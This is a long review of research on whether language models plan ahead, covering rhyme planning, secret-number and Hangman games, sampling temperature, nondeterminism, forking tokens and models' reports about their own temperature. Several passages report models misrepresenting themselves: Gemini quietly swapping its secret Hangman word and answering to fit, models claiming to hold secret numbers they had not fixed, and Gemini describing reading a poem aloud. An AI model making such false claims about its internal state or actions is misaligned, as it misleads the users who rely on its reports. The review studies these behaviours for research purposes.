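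A few features did seem to plan a short phrase. One promoted "night" before the model had written "in the". Boosting it in an ordinary story made the model write that a girl "saw a cat in the night", when she had been about to follow the cat. Boosting a feature for "dream" similarly led to "recurring dream". Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, though. Even in the largest model, only about 10% of steered stories contained the target word, stayed coherent and changed the preceding words to fit it.

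### The last word without the first line

Maar and colleagues reach a much more positive conclusion in *What’s the plan?*. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds they had 105 first lines, of which they used 85 to find a steering direction and 20 to test it. The direction is the difference between average activations. To steer from lines ending like "sick" to lines ending like "pain", for example, they computed

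$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is the average over many first lines with that rhyme. They added $s$ at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. This needs no transcoder, so they could run it on many models.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The rest of the line often changed too. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. Steered towards the sound of "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

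Maar and colleagues test for backward planning by deleting a couplet's first line, so that nothing indicates a rhyme, and having the model regenerate the last word of the second line. In one couplet, the first line ends in "brick" and the second is "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the words up to "every" were leading towards the rhyme, the model should still choose a word that rhymes with "brick" unusually often. They estimate the chance rate from how often the model produces the other nine rhyme sounds. All 23 models did better than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as unsteered lines led to the original one.

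When the researchers steered Gemma2 9B towards the rhyme for "pain", it favoured ending the same line with "enduring sun and rain". After "sun and", "rain" is an obvious ending even for a reader who hasn't seen the first line, so the measure detects real preparation here, but only over two words. Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect in this model to two attention heads, units that each carry one kind of information between positions. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually made a difference only near the end of the second line. In four examples, copying in just these heads' steered activations recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect.

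The a/an test gave a similar result. In all 23 models, steering at the question mark changed both the noun in the answer, such as "elephant" or "whale", and the article before it. Based on both tasks, Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

### Gemma-3-27B and the line break

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) focuses more on where the information is located. It tested 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, first using probes to predict a token eight places ahead. On ordinary text, the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In couplets, where the rhyme word was also about eight tokens past the line break, probes on the largest models did far better. They also did better at the line break than at the positions just after it. Smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3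 models showed no clear difference of this kind, while Gemma-3 models showed one at every size.

The researchers then used patching to test whether the models rely on the information the probes detect. They paired first lines that differed only in their last word, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". While the model continued the "fright" line, they replaced its activations at one position with those from the "fear" line and checked whether the model's new line rhymed with "fear".

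In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break succeeded up to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), with the peak at layer 33 of 62. In the early layers, patching the line break had little effect, while patching the last word of the first line had a strong one. Around layer 30 this reversed, as if the rhyme information had moved from that word to the line break. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 were responsible for most of this transfer. Patching only the information those heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break succeeded 57% of the time.

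None of the other 13 models responded in this way. Even patching every layer at the line break at once produced the new rhyme in at most 7% of lines, against 67% for Gemma-3-27B. Yet patching the rhyme word itself redirected the rhyme in 76% of lines in Qwen3-32B and 75% in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in both models, but the information it detected there had almost no influence on the rhyme.

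The interval is wide because the patching experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and success ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. However, Ma and Rui found the same pattern when they used steering on a larger set of lines. Maar and colleagues had independently found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, which belongs to a family that Ma and Rui did not test. Even Gemma3 27B can rhyme without using the line break. When Maar and colleagues stopped later positions from attending to just one of the line break and the last word, the model could still rhyme by attending to the other, and it failed only when they blocked both.

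### Looking back at the rhyme word

All these studies find that changing the activations at the end of the first line can change the rhyme. What this shows depends on where researchers make the change. In an early layer, the activations at "fright" still mostly represent the word "fright", so replacing them with the activations for "fear" is close to editing the prompt. An improvising model would also rhyme with "fear", because it attends to that word from the final position. Success at the last word of the first line therefore shows that the model uses the rhyme word, but not whether it plans or improvises. Most of the models in the survey by Maar and colleagues responded well only to changes at that word.

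Ma and Rui avoid this problem by looking for influence at the line break, but their stricter test can miss some planning. A model could attend to the first line's rhyme word, such as "fright", from the middle of the next line. It would then be writing towards the rhyme without having stored anything at the line break. The 13 negative results therefore do not show that those models improvise. Ma and Rui also measured only whether the final word rhymed, so their positive result does not show that Gemma-3-27B chooses its middle words to suit the ending. The five heads may carry only the sound of the first line's last word, whereas Haiku represented a specific word, "rabbit".

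The middle of the line is better evidence, but the two tests of backward planning differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it supplied the last word. That steering pushed both the old and the new version of the line towards the new rhyme, so it could easily have hidden a small contribution from the words themselves. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, leaving only the words. Their test can detect a slight preparation, such as "sun and" before "rain", but a model can pass it without having shaped the whole line. The steering direction may also carry meaning as well as sound, since words such as "night", "light" and "bright" are related in both.

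Sorted by the standard they meet, the couplet results look like this:

| What counts as a plan | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the coming rhyme better at the line break than just after it | All Gemma-3 models and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models | Ma and Rui |
| A change at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme | All 23 models | Maar and colleagues |
| A change at the line break changes the rhyme | Gemma-3-27B, out of 14 models | Ma and Rui |
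| The middle of the line favours the rhyme on its own | All 23 models, less strongly in small ones | Maar and colleagues |
| A steered line leads to the new rhyme better than the original line does | Not clearly in any Qwen-3 model up to 14 billion parameters | Hanna and Ameisen |
| Removing a feature for the final word changes earlier words and deletes that word | Not in Gemma-2-2B, on one couplet | Nainani and colleagues |

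If a hidden plan has to affect the words before the planned one, the fourth row is the best evidence that open models have such plans when they write verse. It supports planning over the last few words of a line. At least among the models tested, it is reasonable to call planning universal if that means this modest ability and choosing between "a" and "an". The claim would be misleading if it suggested that every model chooses a rhyme before starting the line and writes towards it, as Haiku seems to have done.

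### Size and training

Size helps in nearly all of these experiments, but it isn't the only factor. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest open model in any of them, showed no handoff to the line break, while Gemma-3-27B did with less than half as many parameters. Ma and Rui don't settle whether the cause is Gemma's design or its training.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common, easy cases. Models constantly have to choose the right article, whereas couplets are rare and each ending needs its own preparation. The researchers also note that in pretraining, the text supplies "an" even if the network failed to prefer it, so the mistake doesn't stop the network from predicting "accountant" next. A model that learns from its own outputs, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning, has to continue from whatever it wrote, which may encourage more planning.

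The evidence on post-training is mixed. In the survey of 23 models, instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher on planning than untuned ones. In Qwen-3, the untuned models were better at choosing "an", and the tuned ones were better at choosing "is" before a single animal. Nainani and colleagues found that the untuned Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 of the programs that its tuned counterpart had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that it had planned. One program the untuned model failed had to compute a number from a formula containing "n+2". The model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign from a wrong formula, and its output followed the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign feature, the model wrote the correct formula.

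## Guessing games in which the model must keep an answer to itself

To play a guessing game, a model has to keep to an unwritten answer through many turns of conversation, which is much more than the few words of preparation a couplet requires. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, discuss the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and the chatbot replies that it has one. After some yes/no questions, the user gives up and asks for the object, and the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

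Suppose the answers so far are that the object is man-made, fits in one hand and contains metal. A spoon and a watch both qualify. When the user asks for the object, the network processes the conversation and gives each of them some probability, and the program draws "spoon". Regenerating the reply deletes "spoon" and gives the network the same conversation again, so the activations and the next-token distribution are the same, but this time the program may draw "watch". Since nothing before the draw differed, an earlier choice of the spoon over the watch can't explain the first reply.

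A person who has decided on a spoon answers each question by checking it against the spoon. Unless she lied or forgot, she would name the spoon every time, and her answers to different questions would also have been true of a spoon. Shanahan and his co-authors think the chatbot instead makes up each answer to fit its previous ones. They use the game as an analogy for the characters a chatbot plays and take no position on what the network represents.

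### Experiments with secret numbers

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a controlled version of the game on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". A program inserted "DONE" in place of the model's reply, so every run had the same text, and therefore the same activations, up to the question about the choice. The models' answers were spread over the ten options. But when the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

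Jahrens and Martinetz predicted this result for rock-paper-scissors with an argument from training. The result held here even for two models that follow instructions in a conversation, which that argument fits less well.

The forum post *There is no one there* describes a test using greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. A Mistral model announced that it had secretly chosen a number between 1 and 100. The same conversation was then continued in two ways, each starting with a different question. The model said its number was above fifty in one continuation and fifty or less in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved the same way. A sceptic could attribute differences between regenerated reveals to random sampling, but that can't explain the different answers here.

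Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They told models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked about a single number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?". They ran 200 separate trials for each number. If a model fixes its number before the question and answers honestly, it says yes to $i$ only in the trials where its number is $i$. The ten probabilities of a yes must then add up to one:

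$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{the question is about } i) = 1$$

Seven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, had a total of zero because they denied every number from 1 to 10. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were in effect judging whether each guess was likely to be right, and said no because each number had only a one-in-ten chance.

A total near one does not show that the model has chosen a number, though. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. It mostly answered yes to seven, a number that people also favour when they choose at random. At a low temperature it answered yes to seven about 90% of the time and almost never to any number other than six or seven. A model would produce this pattern if it had chosen seven, but also if it had chosen no number and seven was the most plausible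 guess.

### Consistent answers without a fixed object

A player can avoid contradictions without having any object in mind, by checking each new answer against the earlier ones. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in games where one model had to secretly pick one of ten numbers or objects and another model tried to guess it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy which item the model had picked, so the question didn't affect the real game. The models that held the secret mostly ran at temperature 0, and in those games random sampling could not explain a change of answer.

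GPT-4o named a different number from one turn to the next 43% of the time, and a different object 23% of the time. Its answer changed at least once in every game. But a second model, acting as judge, found no contradictions in what GPT-4o had told the guesser, so to the guesser these games looked the same as games with a real secret.

Luo and colleagues describe the changes as drift in an internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that the question about the selected item is new text, so the reply shows only what the model favours after reading it. There may have been no earlier belief to drift. In his own games, repeated questions produced similar changes when the model had only been told to choose, and almost none when the prompt stated the choice. But the stated choice was hidden only from the other player. The model could reread it at every turn, so the result doesn't show that activations can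 preserve an unwritten choice.

In a longer game, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant or lighter than a cat. The model contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and only 13.5% of games reached the end without a contradiction. The researchers attribute this mainly to the model not having stored an object. But when they told it the object at every step and gave it correct rankings of all the objects by size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the contradictions therefore seem to come from incorrect comparisons, so this game is weaker evidence about commitment than the short number game.

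This kind of consistency depends on the model's earlier written answers, which become part of the input for each new answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) proposes studying that influence by forcing a model to answer yes in one copy of a conversation and no in another, then recording how the activations at the answer differ. The method then checks whether two questions that produce similar differences also influence each other's answers more strongly.

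### Secrets in private reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, often where the user may never see it. They can write "my word is planet" there and look it up later. Shanahan and his co-authors had already noted that a hidden monologue would solve the problem, as would writing the object into the conversation in encoded form. Hidden reasoning works only if the program keeps it, and standard chat interfaces discard it after each reply.

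Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested the difference this makes. In Hangman, the model chose a secret word and a program guessed letters. In a second game, meant to resemble a training exercise for medical students, the model played a patient with a secret illness and answered questions about symptoms. After four turns the researchers split the conversation into several copies. In one copy they asked for the secret. In each of the others they asked about one candidate that fitted everything so far, including the one the model had just revealed. The model passed if it confirmed its own secret and denied the rest. They played 50 games in each condition, and these are the percentages in which the model passed:

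| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Illness, reasoning discarded | Illness, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

The same networks played both versions, so the written record accounts for nearly all of the difference in Hangman. The illness game is harder to interpret because a model could also fail by revealing its secret, as Qwen3 32B often did.

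A game with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025 shows that a model can change its secret word when the record of its choice disappears. According to the published summary of its reasoning, the model chose "GALAXY" and displayed six blanks. When the user asked whether there was an A, the word in its new reasoning was "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no A. This reply was wrong for "GALAXY", but the user could not have known, because six blanks and no A also fit "JUNGLE".

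A model that reasons in writing can also make up its secret after claiming to have one. Huang and colleagues tested models on a number trick in which the user tells the model to think of four numbers without naming them, then to copy, rearrange and discard numbers step by step. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last number left always matches one that it set aside earlier. DeepSeek-V3 gave two matching numbers in 2.7% of trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in all 150. But the earlier turns contained only acknowledgements such as "Okay! I've got 4 numbers", so R1 could have picked its four numbers at the end and worked through all the steps then. Its success shows that it can follow the steps in writing, but not that it had any numbers in mind when it said it did.

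### What a varying answer leaves open

These experiments give good evidence that the models had not settled on one item before the question, but they don't show that the models represented nothing. A network could represent several candidates at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit", or only the properties that the object must have. Gunnar Zarncke, who devised the test in *There is no one there*, suggests in the comments that a model may hold many possible answers and commit to one only when it has to. The post used the test to argue against consciousness in the models, but he no longer thinks it reveals much about consciousness.

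They also don't show that an unwritten choice is impossible. Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that a model with access only to the public conversation cannot both leave its secret open and answer consistently with it. They consider two words that both fit the conversation so far, where the user asks about a letter that is in only one of them. The model's probabilities for its answer depend only on the conversation, so they are the same whichever word is the secret and cannot be right for both. The proof rules out a secret that could have been different after exactly the same text, but, like the proof by Jahrens and Martinetz, it allows a choice that the text determines. For example, a model could always choose "planet" after a particular opening and answer consistently, even though the user couldn't work out the word from the conversation.

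Picking a secret word or number and storing it are separate abilities. Before the model writes anything, it has no random draw to help it pick, so it would have to derive its choice from details of the conversation, such as the user's exact wording. A commenter on *There is no one there* doubts that models have learned to do this, since sampling normally supplies all the randomness they need. Storage seems less difficult, because later positions can attend to earlier activations. But the commenter thinks that if the network settled on a number only in a late layer, the few layers above might let it name the number but not answer difficult questions about it.

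Some models carry a secret word in their activations. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model trained to give hints about one secret word without ever writing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined twelve models of this kind with a method that turns activations into short descriptions. In one of them, the descriptions named the secret word at 21% of the positions in the user's message, before the model had written any hint. But the model didn't choose the word during the game, because training had fixed it in advance. Reading the word from the activations also doesn't show how the model uses it.

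### What an intervention would have to show

To test whether the model has committed to an object, researchers would have to change the supposed choice without changing the text. Suppose a model usually reveals a piano after one conversation and a teapot after another. They could take the activations at "I have thought of an object" in the teapot conversation and patch them into the piano conversation. If those activations hold the choice, all the later answers should change to fit a teapot, so the model should deny that the object has keys, agree that it can hold water, and finally name a teapot. If only the final answer changed, the activations would hold a preference about what to reveal, but not a choice that guided the earlier answers.

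The effect would also have to last for several turns, whatever the user asked. Patching in activations from an unrelated conversation should not produce a teapot. And erasing the representation of the piano during an ordinary game should disrupt the answers. Otherwise, the researchers might have created a commitment that the model never makes by itself.

Two experiments have done something similar over a much shorter stretch of text. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) replaced a model's activations just before it wrote a two-digit number, using activations for another number that had the same first digit. The researchers then supplied that digit and made no further changes. The model gave the other number's second digit a probability of 0.737, compared with 0.020 in a control that used an unrelated number. Since both numbers had the same first digit, the information about the second digit must have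 come through the stored keys and values.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) used questions to which any number was an acceptable answer, which is closer to a free choice. The researchers made an edit before the answer that changed which number the model would write, then swapped parts of the stored activations between edited and unedited runs. Swapping only the values produced about 54% of the edit's effect on the rest of the number, and swapping only the keys produced about 14%. So stored activations can carry an unwritten choice from one digit to the next. Neither experiment tests whether a model can make such a choice at the start of a game and keep it through later questions. Experiments in which Claude is asked to hold a word in mind while writing about something else come closer, but the user supplies the word.

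### Commitment and consistency in plans

Two drivers may both end up in Rome, though only one was trying to get there. The other had no destination and simply avoided dead ends. Their routes might look equally purposeful on a map, but if a road had been closed, the first driver would have looked for another way to Rome, while the second would have taken any open road.

A model that improvises its way through twenty questions is disposed to continue consistently, which is enough to produce a coherent game and perhaps a coherent story, but it has not decided how the game will end. The sceptic's claim that models keep no unspoken commitments therefore holds up well for the secrets tested here, as long as the model has no private notes. But unspoken plans can still shape the text. For example, the "rabbit" features influenced Haiku's choice of "like" before it wrote "rabbit". That plan may not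 have been a commitment, because "habit" remained available too.

A chatbot's claim that it has already decided how a story will end is poor evidence that it has. The ending may depend on what the user asks next. If the model wrote the ending in its private reasoning and the program kept that reasoning, the model would have a written plan to follow in later chapters.

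## One prompt answered many times

When a chatbot names a spoon in one reply and a watch in the regenerated reply, only the random draw differs. Keshet's argument about chance, which relies on cases like this, is that if a draw picks the words, the model has not decided on them. Whether that follows depends on how much of a text the draws determine and how much the network has already determined before them.

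### Temperature

The program that draws the tokens can make chance matter more or less. It divides every score by the temperature $T$ before it applies softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

This has the same effect as raising each of the original probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to one. Suppose a model gives two endings for a line probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, giving 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which rescale to about 0.55 and 0.45. A low temperature makes the text more predictable by suppressing unlikely tokens, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, also uses 0.5 as its example of one. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the likelier ending approaches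 one. The formula is undefined at zero, so programs treat that setting as greedy decoding.

The division by temperature happens after the network's computation, so lowering the temperature from 1 to zero can turn a 60/40 split into the same answer every time without changing the activations for a given text. Getting the same answer every time is therefore weak evidence that the model has settled on it.

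### Noise drawn in advance

A program can also sample in a way that moves all the chance to the beginning. In the Gumbel-max method, it draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds each number to that token's score, and takes the token with the highest total:

$$x_t = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + U_{t,i})$$

Here $U_{t,i}$ is the noise for token $i$ at step $t$. It follows a Gumbel distribution, and a program can generate it by drawing a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computing $-\ln(-\ln u)$. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) includes the standard proof that this method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

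The result is easy to check with two options. If "rabbit" has probability 0.6 and "habit" 0.4, their scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. "Habit" wins only if its noise exceeds the noise for "rabbit" by more than that. The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers exceeds $d$ with probability $1/(1+e^{d})$, which here is $1/(1+1.5)$, or 0.4.

The program could generate the noise in advance, filling a table with random numbers before anyone types a prompt and using the next row at each step. If the row for the last word contains 0.2 for "rabbit" and 1.1 for "habit", the line will end in "habit" every time the program repeats the run with that table. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the text is deterministic once the noise is fixed.

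This lets researchers ask how a particular text would have read if the prompt or the network had been different. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing. It works out noise that would have produced an existing piece, changes the prompt to ask for work that deserves a different score, and replays the noise so the new version stays close to the old one. Ravfogel and colleagues replayed noise after changing the network instead, and found that even narrowly targeted changes, such as those concerning gender, altered unrelated parts of the text.

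But the answers depend partly on the sampling method. Another method could give each token the same probability as the Gumbel method does and still produce a different answer about how a particular run would have gone. The Gumbel method is also biased toward the original wording, because replaying the noise always raises the probability of the token that the model actually wrote, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes.

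### Greedy decoding on real computers

Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to something other than the usual explanation, which is that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order.

Computers round their results, so the order of additions can matter. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The scores for a user's prompt therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is.

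To measure the effect, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with a large Qwen3 model under greedy decoding. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers used software in which the batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

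Rounding can change a token only when two candidates are almost tied, but the rest of the text then builds on the one chosen. Rounding may have contributed a little to the changing answers in the guessing games that Luo and colleagues ran at temperature 0, but it's unlikely to explain why GPT-4o changed its number so often.

### How one word can select a plan

A small example with invented numbers shows how a chance event early in a line can decide its ending. Suppose a model has written "His hunger was". It gives the line a 0.6 probability of ending in "rabbit" and a 0.4 probability of ending in "habit". Among lines that end in "rabbit", the next word is "like" with probability 0.8. Among lines that end in "habit", it is "like" with probability 0.05. The program draws "like". The probability of "rabbit" is now

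$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.48}{0.50} = 0.96$$

If the program had drawn another word, the probability of "rabbit" would have fallen to 0.12/0.50, or 0.24. The program was as likely to draw another word as the one it drew, so this draw affected the ending more than any preference the model had at the start.

The program chose the next word by comparing random numbers with the scores for each word, without regard to how the line would end. The network made "like" a good word for a line ending in "rabbit" and a poor one for a line ending in "habit", and it will also supply "a starving" to suit the new ending. Chance selected one of the endings that the network had made available.

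The arithmetic doesn't show whether the network represents "rabbit" at this stage. An improvising model could produce the same numbers if "like a" simply made animals more probable later. Telling planning from improvisation requires intervening in the network. Ordinary sampling also changes the middle of a line, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* compared steered lines with sampled ones.

In this example, lowering the temperature can make the favoured ending less common, because temperature acts on individual tokens and not on whole endings. Suppose that "like" has only one rival, that each has probability 0.5, and that the only other uncertain word is the last one. At a temperature of 0.5, "like" and its rival remain equally likely. The last word is then "rabbit" with probability 0.998 after "like" and about 0.09 after the rival, so "rabbit" ends about 54% of lines, down from the original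 60%.

A model's own output can also narrow what it writes next without any random sampling. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, the models used greedy decoding, and their activations predicted later numbers better as each sequence grew. The study's explanation is that a model's own output resembles the text it represents best, so it becomes more certain of the continuation. A second experiment supports this only weakly. The researchers gave Llama 64 numbers drawn at random around an average of 10, and the next number it wrote averaged −1.91. When they gave it 64 numbers it had written itself, the next one averaged 9.39. But with an average of 30, Llama did better with the randomly drawn numbers, and the differences for Qwen were not statistically significant.

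### Tokens that change the outcome

Resampling can find the points in a real text where one word settles the outcome. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, began with a single answer from GPT-3.5. At each token of that answer, they took every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, put it in place of the original token, and had the model finish the answer 30 times. They then combined the final answers, weighting them by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them:

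$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

In this formula, $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers when token $w$ comes at position $t$, and $o_t$ is the distribution just before the model draws that token. A sudden change in $o_t$ marks what the researchers call a forking token.

In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who was born on that date in 1967. Almost every continuation then answered Mia Sara. If the model wrote "Robin" at the same position, the final answers were completely different. The model's confidence was about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last, so measuring it only at the end would not have shown how uncertain the answer had been.

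Some forks came at words that looked much less important. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary remark. In a physics question, the model's own equation worked out to 8.9, but the model gave 9.8 as the answer. The probability of writing "9" as the first digit was 54%, against 29% for "8".

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, most with about 30 questions. The table's second column gives the share of questions with at least one sudden change along the original answer. The third gives the average chance that the model completes an answer without drawing a token that would greatly change the likely outcome.

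| Task | Answers with a sudden change | Chance of avoiding a major fork |
|---|---|---|
| Simple coin puzzles | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% | 33% |
| Mathematics with free answers | 27% | 18% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 26% |
| Stories with two permitted endings | 7% | 27% |

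The columns can disagree because the original answer follows one path, usually the most probable one, while the last column also counts alternatives it didn't take. For example, the coin puzzles had no sudden changes along the original answers, but many other tokens would have led to different final answers.

A token can be uncertain without being a fork. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that methods that look only for uncertain tokens often pick out trivial choices, such as "company" or "company's". The only way to tell whether a token is a fork is to continue the text from each option and compare the results. Other researchers resample whole sentences of written reasoning, and *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that sentences that state a plan often change meaning when resampled.

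Thirty continuations are also too few for a precise estimate. If the true share of an answer is 50%, the typical error with 30 samples is about nine percentage points, so the estimate will jump from token to token even when the true share stays the same. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent movement was sampling error. They tested two open models with 8 billion parameters on 100 multiple-choice questions, taking 200 continuations for each alternative token or sentence, or 1,000 for two of the questions. The curves became smooth nearly everywhere but kept their sharp changes at a few forking points. The remaining differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly as statistical theory predicts for sampling error.

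The later study weakens the impression that a model might change its answer at any word, because it found that only a few tokens make a large difference and most make little. The researchers caution that the answers they studied were short and that the results could differ for longer or more open-ended texts.

In the 2024 paper, Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some idea of what they intend to say, whereas language models "truly decide what to say next on the fly". Someone who says "Billy woke up in a hole" when she meant "hotel" will correct herself, while a model might go on to write a story about a hole. The forks support part of this contrast, since they show that the outcome was not fixed before the critical token. But a model whose activations represented two possible endings would also fork, a possibility the paper mentions for stories.

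Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for such alternatives in the activations of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In their main example, a bookseller makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the model has to work out the profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the right answer is a 3% profit. The model computed the cost correctly, but then wrote that it would "calculate the loss" and answered with a 3% loss. The researchers tried steering it towards the right answer from different points in the text. Steering worked fairly well until the word "loss" and hardly at all after it. Across positions, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would reach the right answer unaided.

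One explanation is that the model had alternatives open until it wrote "loss" and then ruled them out. The written word alone might also explain the result, since any competent continuation of "calculate the loss" will report a loss. A second experiment does somewhat better at separating the activations from the text. Zur and colleagues trained probes to predict the whole distribution of final answers from Llama's activations, and other probes to predict it from the activations of a Gemma model given the same text. The average error was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, while always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. So Llama's activations contained information about the answers it might give that was harder to get from another model's activations on the same text.

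That is evidence that a model can represent several possible outcomes while it writes. It comes from ten mathematics questions. Gemma was the smaller of the two models, which may account for some of the difference. Because the evidence is from probes, it also doesn't show that the model uses these representations to choose its words.

### A model's guess at its own temperature

The network doesn't receive the temperature as an input, so the temperature can affect it only through the words the program has already drawn. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether the temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered that the temperature was low. At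 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered that it was high.

Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection. They require a report to describe an internal state accurately and to be causally linked to that state. Here the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the report. They contrast this with Gemini's description of how it had written a poem, which included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not have done that, and they think it was imitating the way people describe their writing. They aimed to clarify a concept, so they did not measure how often the guesses about temperature were right.

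In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could report their own sampling temperature, which ranged from 0 to 2. They asked the models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting was. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and no model judged the temperature of its own sentences more accurately than another model did.

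Song and colleagues compare the elephant test to taking a sleeping man's temperature and showing him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can say correctly that he has a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the reading. They call a report introspective only if the system can get the information more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation.

These results make it doubtful that the models can tell how random their own words are. They also show that a chatbot's claim to have chosen a word deliberately is no evidence about how random the choice was. Being unable to detect this randomness has little bearing on whether the models decide anything, because people can't observe random activity in their own brains either.

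### Tossing a coin between two plans

An action can express a plan even if chance selected the plan, so it is false that random output can never express a decision. For example, a cook has planned a fish dinner and a mushroom dinner and likes them equally. She tosses a coin, it comes up fish, and she goes out to buy lemons. The coin toss explains why she is making fish rather than mushrooms, but she buys the lemons because of her plan for the fish.

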